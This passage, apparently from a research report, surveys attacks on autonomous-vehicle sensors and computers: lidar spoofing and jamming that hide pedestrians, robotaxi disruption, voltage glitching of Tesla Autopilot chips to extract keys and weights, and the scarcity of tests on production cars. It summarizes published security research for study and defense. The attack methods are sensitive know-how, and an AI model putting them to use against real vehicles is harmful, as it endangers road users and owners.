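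Ultrasonic parking sensors remain common in other brands, so the 2016 results are still relevant, although newer sensors may handle noise better. The lidar research never applied to Tesla's customer cars, which have no lidar. It matters mostly for robotaxis and the smaller number of privately owned cars with lidar.

### What newer lidars do to resist spoofing

A lidar fires many thousands of pulses in different directions and combines the echoes into a *point cloud*, a three-dimensional map made of points. To create a false object, an attacker has to place enough points in a convincing shape. Early attacks managed about ten. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues showed that about 60 points were enough when shaped to exploit weaknesses in the neural network that interprets the point cloud.

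Nearly all of this work used one model, the Velodyne VLP-16. Takami Sato, who had led the road-patch attack on openpilot, and his colleagues examined nine commercial models to see whether the results held for other lidars. They presented the study, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), at the NDSS conference in 2024.

With better optics, the team injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16. A car close ahead needs only about 2,000, so an attacker could draw the whole vehicle without having to exploit a weakness in the neural network. But this requires *synchronization*. The attacker detects the lidar's pulses, predicts when it will fire in each direction and times every false echo accordingly. Newer lidars have two features that prevent this:

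- *Timing randomization* varies the interval between pulses, so the attacker cannot predict the next one.
- *Pulse fingerprinting* gives each pulse a recognizable form. The Hesai XT32, for example, fires pulses in pairs and apparently checks the gap between them.

The team measured how many false points it could inject into seven of the lidars. It used synchronized attacks on the two older models and random pulses on the others.

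| Lidar | Protection | False points |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None, but fires two lasers at once | 9,711 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomization | 28 |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomization | 3,203 |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomization | 19,182 |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomization | 321 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 |

The danger of an attack depends on where the false points land as well as how many there are. The Horizon received the most false points, but they landed at random distances and formed no shape. Even on the VLP-32c, false points always came in pairs at the same distance, because the attacker could not spoof its two lasers separately. Sato and colleagues could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, the model earlier researchers had relied on.

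The strength of the randomization also matters. The paper gives a typical position error of 26 meters for the Horizon and 1.5 meters for the Helios. By the paper's formula, both figures should be about half as large, but the Horizon's error would still be much larger. A false car would be unrecognizable on the Horizon but only blurred on the Helios.

Manufacturers introduced these features to stop neighboring lidars from interfering with each other, not to resist attacks. A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, and the added laser power could endanger people's eyes.

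### Hiding objects without precise timing

The 2024 study introduced a removal attack that can hide an object without the attacker having to predict anything. The attacker floods the lidar with pulses at a faster rate than the lidar fires its own. Nearly every measurement then picks up a false echo, and the points that belonged to a car or a person scatter to random distances or vanish, so the software finds no recognizable shape there. In one test, the attack hid five sedans.

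This attack is closer to jamming than to spoofing, and timing randomization does little against it. Fingerprinting works better, because a random pulse only occasionally matches the expected pattern. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues therefore developed a version that concentrates its pulses on the moments when the lidar is scanning the target. In laboratory tests on two fingerprinting lidars, the original attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the targeted area, while the new version removed 96% on one lidar and 100% on the other.

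Later work on robot navigation supports the distinction between creating false objects and hiding real ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which uses false points to distort a vehicle's estimate of its position, recommends lidars with randomized pulses as an effective defense. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), which covers removal attacks, argues that no existing protection is enough to keep a lidar from missing pedestrians.

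### A moving car at 60 km/h

Before the 2025 study, no published lidar attack had worked on a vehicle traveling faster than 5 km/h. The main obstacle was aiming at a sensor the size of a large cup from far away. Sato's team found the lidar with an infrared camera, which detects the sensor's laser light, and used a motor to keep the attack aimed at it from up to 110 meters away.

On a private road, the team drove a car with a lidar on its roof past a pedestrian standing two meters from the lane, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. They then checked whether detection software found the pedestrian in the lidar data. With a Livox Horizon, which has timing randomization, the removal attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 meters away, which is about the braking distance from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The attack was no less effective at higher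 speeds.

The results against the Hesai AT128, a fingerprinting lidar, are harder to interpret. At 60 km/h the attack succeeded every time down to 40 meters, but only 50% of the time between 30 and 20 meters. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their equipment sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's pulses. However, even without an attack, the software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range, so the attack may have had no effect there.

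A human was controlling the car in these drives, so it did not react to the lidar. In a separate test, the researchers attacked a small autonomous vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle normally stopped seven meters short of an inflatable car, but under the removal attack it hit the inflatable car at about 5 km/h. A false wall made the vehicle brake from 15 km/h to a stop and stay stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

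This was the first published lidar attack on a vehicle that was driving itself, but the vehicle used the older VLP-32c, which has neither protection. No test combined road speed, a modern lidar and autonomous driving. The researchers expect the attack to work under those combined conditions, and the high-speed measurements make that plausible for a car that depends on a single lidar. A car that also relies on cameras and radar might still detect the pedestrian.

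A car should be able to tell from the flood of random points that something is wrong, and slow down. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip designed to keep measuring instead. It chooses new random parameters for every shot and accepts only echoes that match them.

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated electromagnetic interference with a lidar's electronics, which requires no laser. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) reports that a Munich team presented an attack in August 2026 that uses special tape stuck over a lidar or camera. The attacker would have to touch the car first, which is not difficult when it is parked.

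### Sensors, Apollo software and robotaxis in service

None of these experiments used a working robotaxi. The lidars were commercial products, whereas Waymo designs its own lidars, whose protections are not public. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo's cars may have defenses they don't know about. Before publication, they reported their findings to companies that use lidar in highly automated cars.

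Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go robotaxi service, publishes a driving system called Apollo. The 2019 attack by Cao's team targeted Apollo's lidar perception. In the 2025 study, researchers attacked a stationary Hesai XT32 lidar, and Apollo 6.0's object detector missed a real car 12 meters away in 98% of frames over 15 seconds. These tests show weaknesses in the published software, but they don't show that an Apollo Go taxi would miss the same car, since the service may run different models and combine lidar with other sensors.

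There appears to be no published sensor attack on a Waymo or Apollo Go car carrying passengers. Most publicly recorded interference with operating robotaxi services involves people obstructing the cars.

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the expansion of robotaxis began placing traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped and did not move again until someone removed the cone. The sensors correctly detected an object on the hood, and the activists exploited the cars' cautious response to it. This had much the same effect as the false wall in the Autoware test, but required no laser.

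In a 2025 prank, Riley Walz coordinated 50 simultaneous requests for Waymo rides to a dead-end street, and the cars caused a traffic jam. Waymo then disabled rides within two blocks for several hours, according to de Boer in *Hackers Block US Road With 50 Self-Driving Cars in Cyber Attack*. Walz used the app's normal booking function and hacked nothing, despite the article's title, so the weakness was in how Waymo managed its fleet.

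Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (2026) uses the prank to raise the broader concern that a robotaxi's cloud connection, positioning system and sensors are all possible ways in for attackers. Remote assistance is another possible way in. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer confirmed that remote workers, some of them in the Philippines, sometimes guide cars in difficulty. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties were alarmed by the security risks. Their concern is reasonable, because someone who took over the remote assistance channel might influence many cars at once, but the hearing did not reveal any intrusion.

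## Extracting software from Tesla's Autopilot computer

Explaining how a car responds to a jammed radar or dazzled camera usually requires reading its software, although the attacks themselves require no knowledge of it. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) found a way to copy Tesla's secret driving software from the Autopilot computer by voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs a chip's power supply. Unlike Keen Lab's remote takeover, this method requires having the computer on a workbench.

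### When the software was easier to read

In January 2017, an independent researcher known as Green, who posts online as @greentheonly and "verygreen", bought the central display and instrument cluster of a salvaged Tesla on eBay. He wanted to confirm that the cars ran Linux and that Tesla was violating the Linux license, which requires companies that distribute Linux to share the source code, according to his slides, *Tesla: a study of a security trainwreck* (2020). Tesla now publishes the open-source parts of its self-driving computer's operating system, but not the driving software.

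Green got a car of his own that March and found an unencrypted copy of the Autopilot software on its central display. Tesla had signed every component, but the car checked the signatures only during installation and accepted older versions with known flaws. Green used one of those flaws to gain root access to the Autopilot computer. Tesla responded by making the computer's access codes change at every start. In December 2017, Tesla also made Linux verify system files as it read them.

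Green calls this last measure ineffective in his slides but doesn't explain why. In an earlier forum post, *Seeing the world in autopilot, part deux*, he wrote that it had been "near impossible to maintain any sort of presence there" since about the end of 2017. He may have found a way around the new check in the meantime.

These measures protected the software from being changed, but not from being read. Tencent Keen Security Lab found that the software image of its 2018 test car was still unencrypted.

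Green regained access by luck, when an Autopilot computer he had bought on eBay turned out to be an unlocked developer unit. He and another enthusiast used it to draw the software's detections over camera footage from Paris. The system tracked 20 pedestrians at once, but it missed one in a reddish jacket and mistook a container for a vehicle. It also mistook a poster for a pedestrian, the kind of error that phantom attacks cause deliberately. Green did not count the errors, so the videos show what kinds of mistakes this version made but not how often.

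### A chain of checks

A computer that checks software only during installation will run whatever someone later puts into its storage. *Secure boot* closes this gap by checking the software at every start, in a chain:

1. The chip first runs a small program that the manufacturer has built permanently into it.
2. This program compares the manufacturer's certificate with a fingerprint stored in the chip.
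3. It uses the certificate to check the digital signature on the next program, and runs that program only if the signature is valid.
4. The next program checks the one after it in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

Only the manufacturer has the secret key needed to sign the software, and changing a single byte invalidates the signature. An attacker who rewrites the storage therefore cannot get the computer to run the altered software.

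The weak point is that each stage relies on the previous one's approval, and nothing checks the built-in program at the beginning. If an attacker gets a false certificate past the first check, the later checks can approve the attacker's software even when they work correctly.

### What a voltage drop does

Breaking the cryptography behind a signature is practically impossible, but the check ends with an instruction that amounts to "if the signature is invalid, stop."

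Processors calculate correctly only within a certain voltage range. A momentary drop in voltage can make the processor store a wrong value or skip an instruction. If it skips the instruction to stop, it runs the software it should have rejected. Christian Werling of TU Berlin described this in Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*: "It has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code."

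Most attempts fail. Too small a disturbance does nothing, and too large a one crashes or restarts the computer, so attackers automate the process and repeat it until it works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the equipment makes *r* attempts per second, the average wait is

1/(*pr*) seconds.

A method that works 1% of the time at 200 attempts per second takes about half a second on average to succeed, while one that works 10% of the time at three attempts per second takes more than three seconds.

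The equipment is cheap. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) puts the starting price for voltage glitching at tens of US dollars.

### The Nvidia chip in earlier Autopilot computers

In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked the Nvidia Tegra X2, the type of chip in Tesla's Autopilot hardware 2 and 2.5. They used an Nvidia developer module instead of a Tesla computer.

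The chip contained a hidden program that Nvidia used to load test software and disabled in the products it sold. The program did not check signatures. A voltage drop corrupted the chip's check of whether the test mode was allowed, which let the team run its own code with the highest privileges. The first two successes came after about eight hours of automated attempts. After narrowing the search, the team could repeat the attack in less than ten seconds.

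With this access, the researchers copied the protected startup program and the keys for decrypting the next stage. They warned that someone could hide a small device in a product to repeat the glitch at every startup.

Nvidia reproduced the attack and confirmed that it also affected earlier chips, but said all its newer chips in this family had countermeasures. A software update could not easily fix the chips already in use. Nvidia suggested that manufacturers could use tough resin or metal shielding to make the chips harder to reach.

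The team did not extract any Tesla software. Anyone who wanted to read Tesla's code had little need for the attack at the time, because the software on these computers was unencrypted. The study matters more as an early warning, because a chip for self-driving cars still lacked protection against such faults two decades after smartcard makers began adding it around 2000.

### Hardware 3: a computer from a scrapped car

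In hardware 3, introduced in 2019, Tesla replaced the Nvidia processors with chips of its own design and encrypted the storage. Three TU Berlin doctoral students, Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob, broke into this computer too and presented the attack in December 2023 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

The researchers had already attacked Tesla's central display, as Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues described earlier that year in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (2023). That attack let them temporarily activate features that owners normally have to pay for, according to *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the Chaos Computer Club's summary of the December talk.

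The researchers attacked Autopilot using a circuit board from a scrapped car and about €600 worth of tools. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) explains that a glitch let them start a recovery version of Linux, which had fewer restrictions than the normal system and allowed them to log in. Preparing the board took several months.

They recovered:

- program code from the Autopilot system;
- cryptographic keys, including one unique to that computer, which it uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers;
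- GPS positions;
- a video of the previous driver, which the computer had deleted but not overwritten.

Some of the data remained unreadable because of the encryption.

Keysight called the technique "not groundbreaking" and was surprised that Tesla's chip had no protection against it. Keysight sells security testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but the researchers were also surprised by how easily they had reached company secrets. They assumed that every Tesla had the weakness, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin researchers hack Tesla's autopilot*, which summarizes a report in Der Spiegel.

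The researchers did not regard the attack as a danger to drivers. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart* explains that an attacker would have to remove the computer carefully and put it back together with the glitching equipment. The researchers described Tesla's security as generally good. They told Tesla about the attack before the talk, but the company did not answer Der Spiegel's questions about it.

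### "Elon mode"

The press was most interested in a hidden driving mode that the students found and activated. Green had revealed it in June 2023. He said it had no "nags", the reminders to keep hands on the steering wheel, and that "the braking is less intense," according to Tesla North's *Federal Regulators Probe Tesla’s ‘Elon Mode’ Amid Safety Concerns* (2023). Green, not Tesla, coined the name "Elon mode", according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot’s ‘Elon Mode’ draws attention from regulators*. The Berlin team reported its name as "Executive Mode".

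The researchers found that the driver no longer had to hold the wheel regularly in this mode. Some reports went further and claimed that it let a Tesla drive completely autonomously, but nothing the researchers reported suggests that the car drove any better. It was still a Level 2 system, but it did less to keep the driver supervising it.

On July 26, 2023, before the Berlin talk, the discovery led NHTSA to order Tesla to explain an Autopilot setting that let people drive for long periods without prompts to apply force to the steering wheel. The agency asked how many customer cars contained the setting, how many had it switched on, how to activate it and whether any had crashed. Tesla faced penalties of up to $26,315 a day if it did not answer fully. Futurism reported that Tesla replied on time, but its answer did not become public.

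NHTSA's letter is evidence both for and against outside analysis. The regulator had only recently learned of a setting that weakened an important safeguard, and an outsider had made it public. But NHTSA also worried that the publicity would lead more drivers to try to activate the setting.

### Hardware 4: about six seconds per success

Tesla introduced its next Autopilot computer, hardware 4, in 2023. Kühnapfel and colleagues presented an attack on it at RuhrSec, a German security conference. The attack was mostly the same as before, and the team found no new protection against glitching.

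The researchers made 60,083 attempts and succeeded 292 times, with no false positives. That is a success rate of only 0.49%, or one success in about 206 attempts. But the equipment made 33.38 attempts per second, so the average wait was

206/33.38 ≈ 6.2 seconds.

If the attempts were independent, the chance of no success in 30 seconds would be below 1%. The measurement took half an hour and covered one chip, so other chips may be easier or harder to glitch. The figures also exclude the work of preparing the board. But once the set-up worked on this chip, the researchers needed only a few seconds to get past secure boot.

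### Encrypted storage and network weights

Getting past secure boot did not expose everything, because Hardware 4 has two further layers of protection. One encrypts the storage with a key specific to that computer, so someone who removes the storage chip and reads it elsewhere should find only scrambled data.

The other protects the *weights*, the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine how it responds to an image. They are probably the most valuable part of the software, since they are the result of Tesla's training data and computing power. Tesla protects them in several steps:

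1. The car downloads the weights from Tesla in encrypted form.
2. Tesla sends the key for them separately, also encrypted and with a signature.
3. A processor in the Autopilot computer checks the signature, decrypts the key and encrypts it again for storage, using a secret that belongs to that chip.
4. When the computer needs the network, it loads the encrypted weights into protected memory in the neural-network processor and decrypts them there.

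The decrypted weights never leave this protected memory, so even someone with root access to Linux cannot simply copy them. But the key was briefly in another processor's ordinary memory, where the team could extract it. Someone with the key and the encrypted download could presumably decrypt the weights outside the car.

The slides list three keys that researchers could extract: the key that identifies the computer to Tesla, the key for the weights and, with a question mark, the storage key. The secrets from which the chip derives other keys seemed safe. The team warns that glitching threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", but the slides do not report a decrypted network or tests on one.

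The safer keys stayed inside a *key slot*, a compartment in the encryption hardware. Software can use a key in the slot to encrypt or decrypt data but cannot read the key itself. The team recommends that designers use key slots wherever possible, although this would make research like theirs harder.

### A closing window

Kühnapfel and colleagues broke into hardware 4 with much the same attack as before, but they conclude that "the window for 3rd party analysis is closing." Access to the computer now reveals less than it used to. In 2017, Green could read the Autopilot software from another computer in the car. On hardware 4, a researcher has to glitch the chip and then find keys for the storage and the weights. If Tesla stores those keys in key slots, a successful glitch will no longer expose them.

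Tesla could also make future chips harder to glitch. Bittner and colleagues describe circuits that shut the chip down when its voltage drops suddenly, and programs that check every important decision twice. No countermeasure stops every glitch, so they recommend combining several.

Some car parts already have such defenses. *Happy Little Accidents*, the summary of a 2025 TROOPERS talk, describes an attack on a Mercedes-Benz immobilizer, the device that keeps a car from starting without the right key. The immobilizer had voltage and clock monitors and active memory protection, and the researchers achieved only "partial breakthroughs". A driving computer is harder to protect because its chips have several power supplies and use much more power, but Tesla designs its own chips and can build in monitoring from the start.

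No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a successful extraction from a Tesla computer newer than hardware 4. Green was still taking Autopilot computers apart in 2025, and the Berlin team thanked him for supplying hardware and answering questions. He told the Washington Post that Tesla had tightened access to crash data so much that he could no longer recover it from new crashes.

### The crash data Tesla could not find

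Green's remark came from experience with a court case. In April 2019, a Model S with Autopilot on hit a parked truck and two people standing beside it in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how the car's record of the crash went missing and was later recovered.

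Moments after the crash, the Autopilot computer sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" that contained what its cameras had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. When the victims' lawyers later asked for the snapshot, Tesla said it did not have it.

In 2024, the lawyers got the Autopilot computer back from the Florida Highway Patrol and asked Green for help. Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it contained. Green objected because the computer might update itself and overwrite the evidence, a risk an expert witness for the victims also described. Green worked from a copy of the storage instead. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

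The recording showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, but had planned a path through the truck. Tesla used the recording to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the victims' lawyers used it to argue that the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and returned a $243 million verdict against it, which Tesla asked the judge to overturn. The judge had earlier found too little evidence that Tesla withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it.

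The data gave both sides the same facts to argue about, but it did not establish who was to blame. Without Green, the victims would not have had the data at trial, and the company they were suing had the only other copy.

### Protection and outside access

Tesla has good reasons to lock its computers. The Berlin researchers expected competitors to use the extraction method to copy parts of Autopilot. Attackers could also use extracted weights to run a white-box search like the one that produced the road patch against openpilot.

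Encryption also protects drivers' privacy. The students bought a board from a scrap dealer and could reconstruct the former owner's journeys, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode*. A thief or another buyer could have done the same. Better encryption and proper deletion of the data would have prevented this.

But outsiders cannot check what a car records without looking inside it. When the Mozilla Foundation reviewed Tesla's privacy practices, Tesla did not answer its questions, and the reviewers relied mostly on the company's own policy. A written policy cannot provide evidence like the deleted video on the scrapped board.

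Crash investigators need the camera recordings, the list of detected objects and the commands the car sent, but not the network's weights. So Tesla could give owners, courts and regulators a reliable way to read a car's crash record while keeping the network encrypted to protect its intellectual property. Security testing is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because researchers need at least to run the network on images of their choice and read its output. Tesla could allow that on a test computer without revealing the weights, but someone could still use the network's output to develop attacks, as Keen Lab did with its stickers.

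## Why production systems are studied less than academic prototypes

Tesla encrypts its network weights, which keeps outsiders from studying its driving software directly. Researchers can test some attacks without the weights, for example by driving a car past an adversarial sticker, but they have seldom done so. Most researchers who publish attacks test them only on public models or in simulators.

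### Counting the tests on production cars

Wang and colleagues listed six papers from 2017 to 2024 that used patches or posters to hide or fake traffic signs in the physical world. Only two of the six tested a production car. Each of these two tested a single model, which one of them did not name, and tried each attack only once.

That list covers only hiding and appearing attacks, so it leaves out the altered speed limits that Harman and McAfee tried on real cars. Surveys of academic papers also easily miss reports that companies such as McAfee and Keen Lab published themselves.

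A survey by Shen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the wider field. It covered 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 on attacks on driving AI and defenses against them. Only 25.4% of this work examined how a whole driving system behaved, and the figure was 7.4% for camera-based object detection, the most popular target. For whole-system tests, the survey lists eight papers that used a simulator and three that used a real vehicle.

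Two of those three are the phantom experiments and the Tesla sticker study by Jing and colleagues. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) started with 9,748 search results up to January 2024 and kept 21 papers that attacked a neural network and reported what the vehicle then did. In its table, only the same two studies have a production car as the target. The table lists the road-patch study under simulation, although Sato's team also drove a Toyota Camry with false lane data, so the number of production-car studies depends on what counts as a test.

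The screening also showed that some papers use the phrase "real-world" loosely. In some cases, the claimed real-world evaluation consisted only of filming traffic signs with a camera mounted on an ordinary car.

A newer survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, covers 48 papers from 2019 to 2025. It reports that most of the papers tested their attacks on recorded data or in simulators and that only some tested them physically. It gives no count for production cars, and its main table lists Tesla's Autopilot under simulation tools.

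The surveys overlap and measure different things, so their counts cannot be added together. But in every survey that allows a count, no more than three papers tested a production car.

### Closed software and short-lived results

Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed were white-box, and only 9.3% were black-box. Nobody outside Tesla can run a white-box search on Tesla's network, so an outside researcher can either build the attack on a public model and hope it transfers, or search by trial and error. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found only four papers that treated the model as a black box, and two of them were the production-car studies.

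Trial and error is slow when the dashboard is the only output researchers can see. Wang's team needed about three minutes per pass. At that rate, the 87 queries in Jing's search for the best sticker would take over four hours, and the researchers would have no score to tell them whether they were getting closer to it.

Hidden internal states make failed attacks hard to explain. When most of the sign attacks failed, Wang's team could not tell how often the car's network had recognized the sign despite the sticker and how often the car's memory of signs had covered a brief missed detection. Researchers who test a public detector can at least examine its output for every frame.

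Software updates are another problem, because few cars may still run the tested version by the time a result is published. In 2021, Jing and colleagues published a study of Tesla software from 2018. Chen and colleagues tested openpilot 0.9.7, the latest stable version at the time, but comma.ai introduced a new training architecture with the next major version that same year.

These difficulties are well documented, but their effect on researchers' choices is partly inferred. Shen's team, Khan's team and Jamshidiyan Tehrani's team all discuss why so few people test real vehicles, but none of them mentions that results go out of date.

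### What a road test costs

The reasons researchers give are mostly practical. Shen and colleagues call tests with real vehicles "generally unaffordable for most academic research groups" and give a price of $250,000 per vehicle. They also mention the need for a test site, the engineering work and the danger. Khan and colleagues cite cost, safety regulations and the availability of equipment.

The $250,000 figure makes sense for a self-driving research vehicle, but a family car with lane-keeping costs far less, and Wang's team borrowed or rented all four of its cars. Vehicle price may therefore explain why so few academics test robotaxi-style systems, but it does not explain the lack of tests on Level 2 cars well.

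A safe place to drive is harder to get. Sato's team had no private test site and would not put its patch on a public road. Wang's team used the roof of a parking structure, made sure nobody else was there, and placed its altered signs where drivers on public roads could not see them. This caution limited the tests to 5 mph, too slow to show how the attacks would work in traffic.

Danger is the strongest practical reason production systems are studied less, especially for attacks meant to cause a crash. Chen and colleagues chose simulation because road tests take time and money and put people and vehicles at risk. In one of their scenarios, a car traveling at 50 mph approaches another traveling at 30 mph, which suddenly brakes to a stop. Repeating this on a track would require soft targets, a way to take control from the attacked system, and probably spare parts for repairs.

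Speed matters because the distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed:

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*)

A car braking firmly at 7 m/s² needs about 13 meters to stop from 30 mph and 60 meters from 65 mph, not counting reaction time. An attack that delays braking by half a second may be harmless on the roof of a parking garage but fatal on a highway, so results from low-speed tests may not hold at high speed.

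### Copyright and computer-crime law

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including the software in a car. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, and one has covered security research on cars since 2016. The current version runs from October 2024 to October 2027.

The exemption for "good-faith security research" allows researchers to bypass the locks on a lawfully acquired device. They must work in an environment designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. The exemption does not protect them from other laws or cover selling or distributing tools for breaking the locks. It covers only the search for security flaws, so research on a sticker attack probably qualifies, but a study of how often a car fails to detect children, with no attacker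 involved, might not.

Computer-crime law is a separate risk. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue.

US law probably discourages some people from extracting car software, particularly those without a university or company to defend them. But it cannot explain why so few people test cars by driving them past altered signs, which doesn't involve bypassing a lock. It also doesn't govern teams working abroad, such as the Berlin students who glitched Tesla's computers. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that legal constraints in various countries may push researchers toward simulation, but they don't name a law or case.

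### Bug bounties and confidentiality

A bug bounty can remove some of the legal risk of breaking into one's own car. In 2018 Tesla promised not to pursue copyright or hacking claims against approved researchers who followed its rules and registered their cars for research, a kind of promise called a *safe harbor*. It also offered to help restore a car's software if their work damaged it.

Bounties and contest prizes do less to encourage research on perception. Tesla's bounty did not cover the emergency-light study, and Synacktiv won its contest prizes for breaking into the car's computers. Researchers who want to be paid therefore have good reason to look for software flaws, though it is unknown how many have chosen their work for this reason.

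Manufacturers can also set conditions on what researchers publish. Wang's study reported its success rates but kept the car models anonymous under an agreement. Other teams therefore cannot repeat the tests on the vulnerable car, which is a loss in a field with so few tests.

### Rules in Europe and China

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must assess the risks, test their protections, watch for new attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority must also run tests to check that the protections are in place.

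The regulation therefore requires testing, but not published results or access for outsiders. A carmaker could satisfy the authority with a thorough study of sticker attacks without sharing it with independent researchers. The United States does not take part in this approval system, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, affect researchers more directly. Manufacturers must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. People who find a flaw generally may not publish it before the manufacturer has a fix, unless the manufacturer agrees and they notify the authorities. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the manufacturer.

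Under these rules, a Chinese team could still report a flaw to Tesla, but it could not share the unpublished details with a foreign university. The requirement to wait for a fix is awkward for perception attacks because a fix may never come, and it is unclear whether a misleading sticker counts as a product vulnerability. Keen Lab published its main Tesla reports before the rules existed. Chinese universities have continued to publish attacks on public driving models. An effect on production-car research is plausible but has not been measured.

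### Why simulators make better papers

Academic papers need results that reviewers can measure and other teams can repeat. A simulator makes both possible. It also records everything that happens. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that this is useful for improving an attack and often impossible on a real car.

The number of runs alone makes a large difference. Suppose an attack fails in all of *n* independent runs. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

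1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an attack fails in all three of its test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With 30 failed runs the limit falls to 9.5%, and with 1,000 to 0.3%. Wang's team was limited to three passes per sign, while the cruise-control attack on openpilot ran 1,000 times in a simulator. Within each combination Wang's team tested, all three passes gave the same result, so statistical tests could not estimate the variation.

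Shen and colleagues argue for relying mostly on simulation. They found real vehicles better than simulation only in fidelity, meaning how closely a test resembles actual driving. Simulation was better for cost, safety, flexibility, speed and repeatability. They then built PASS, a shared platform that runs attacks in a simulator and uses real vehicles mainly to make the simulation more accurate.

PASS improves on tests with single images. The team used it to test stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that success against the detector often contradicted the simulated car's behavior. For representative attacks, the team reported that simulator results were highly correlated with physical ones. That is a good reason to use a simulator to study a known driving system, but a simulator cannot reproduce a network that only the manufacturer has.

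Researchers also do not always share the materials others need to repeat their work. Shen's team found code for at most about a fifth of the papers from security conferences, compared with more than half of those from computer vision and machine learning conferences. Among papers on sensor attacks, it found code for one in 12. This adds work to a production-car test, because a team may first have to rebuild the attack.

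### A typical study, step by step

*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that research on public software can be convincing without testing a production system. The paper describes an attack on object tracking, which bridges brief gaps in detection. According to the paper, an attack on detection alone would have to succeed in 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have an effect.

*ControlLoc* exploits the tracker instead of trying to outlast it:

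1. The attacker puts a printed patch on the back of a car.
2. In a few frames, the patch makes the detector lose the box that marks the car's position and report a similar box slightly to one side.
3. The tracker assumes that both boxes belong to the same car and concludes that the car is moving sideways.
4. The tracker continues this false movement for a while, even after the patch stops working.

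A car ahead can then seem to be leaving the lane, so the vehicle behind it does not brake. A parked car can seem to be moving into the lane, so the vehicle stops unnecessarily.

The attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases on recorded driving data and in 77.5% of physical tests, in which a real car carried the patch. It targeted detection and tracking models that the researchers could run themselves, and it required full knowledge of the detector. The collisions and emergency stops occurred in a simulator running Baidu's Apollo, at an average rate of 81.3%.

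This careful study of a real weakness in tracking goes further than most by showing how the error affects the car's movement, but it does not show that any car on sale would make the same tracking error. "Real vehicle", "industry-grade" and "production" can each describe a different part of an experiment, and a quick reader could assume they all describe the car under attack.

Apollo has become the standard substitute for a complete driving system. Nine of the 21 papers in Jamshidiyan Tehrani's survey used it, and five used the CARLA simulator, including one that used both. Apollo is a sensible choice because it includes planning and control, but it was designed for cars with lidar, so it is a poor model of a camera-only Tesla.

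Even when production software is open, a simulation may not include all of it. Chen and colleagues had to write their own version of the panda's safety checks because the originals were not available in the simulation they used. Their results for openpilot's command limits therefore depend on how closely that version matches the original.

### Model cars and end-to-end driving

Some researchers use small vehicles to get physical results without the danger. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes one camera, clear lane markings, controlled lighting, speeds of 1 to 2 meters per second and no special defenses. These conditions are reasonable for comparing attacks, but they remove many of the difficulties of an attack on the road.

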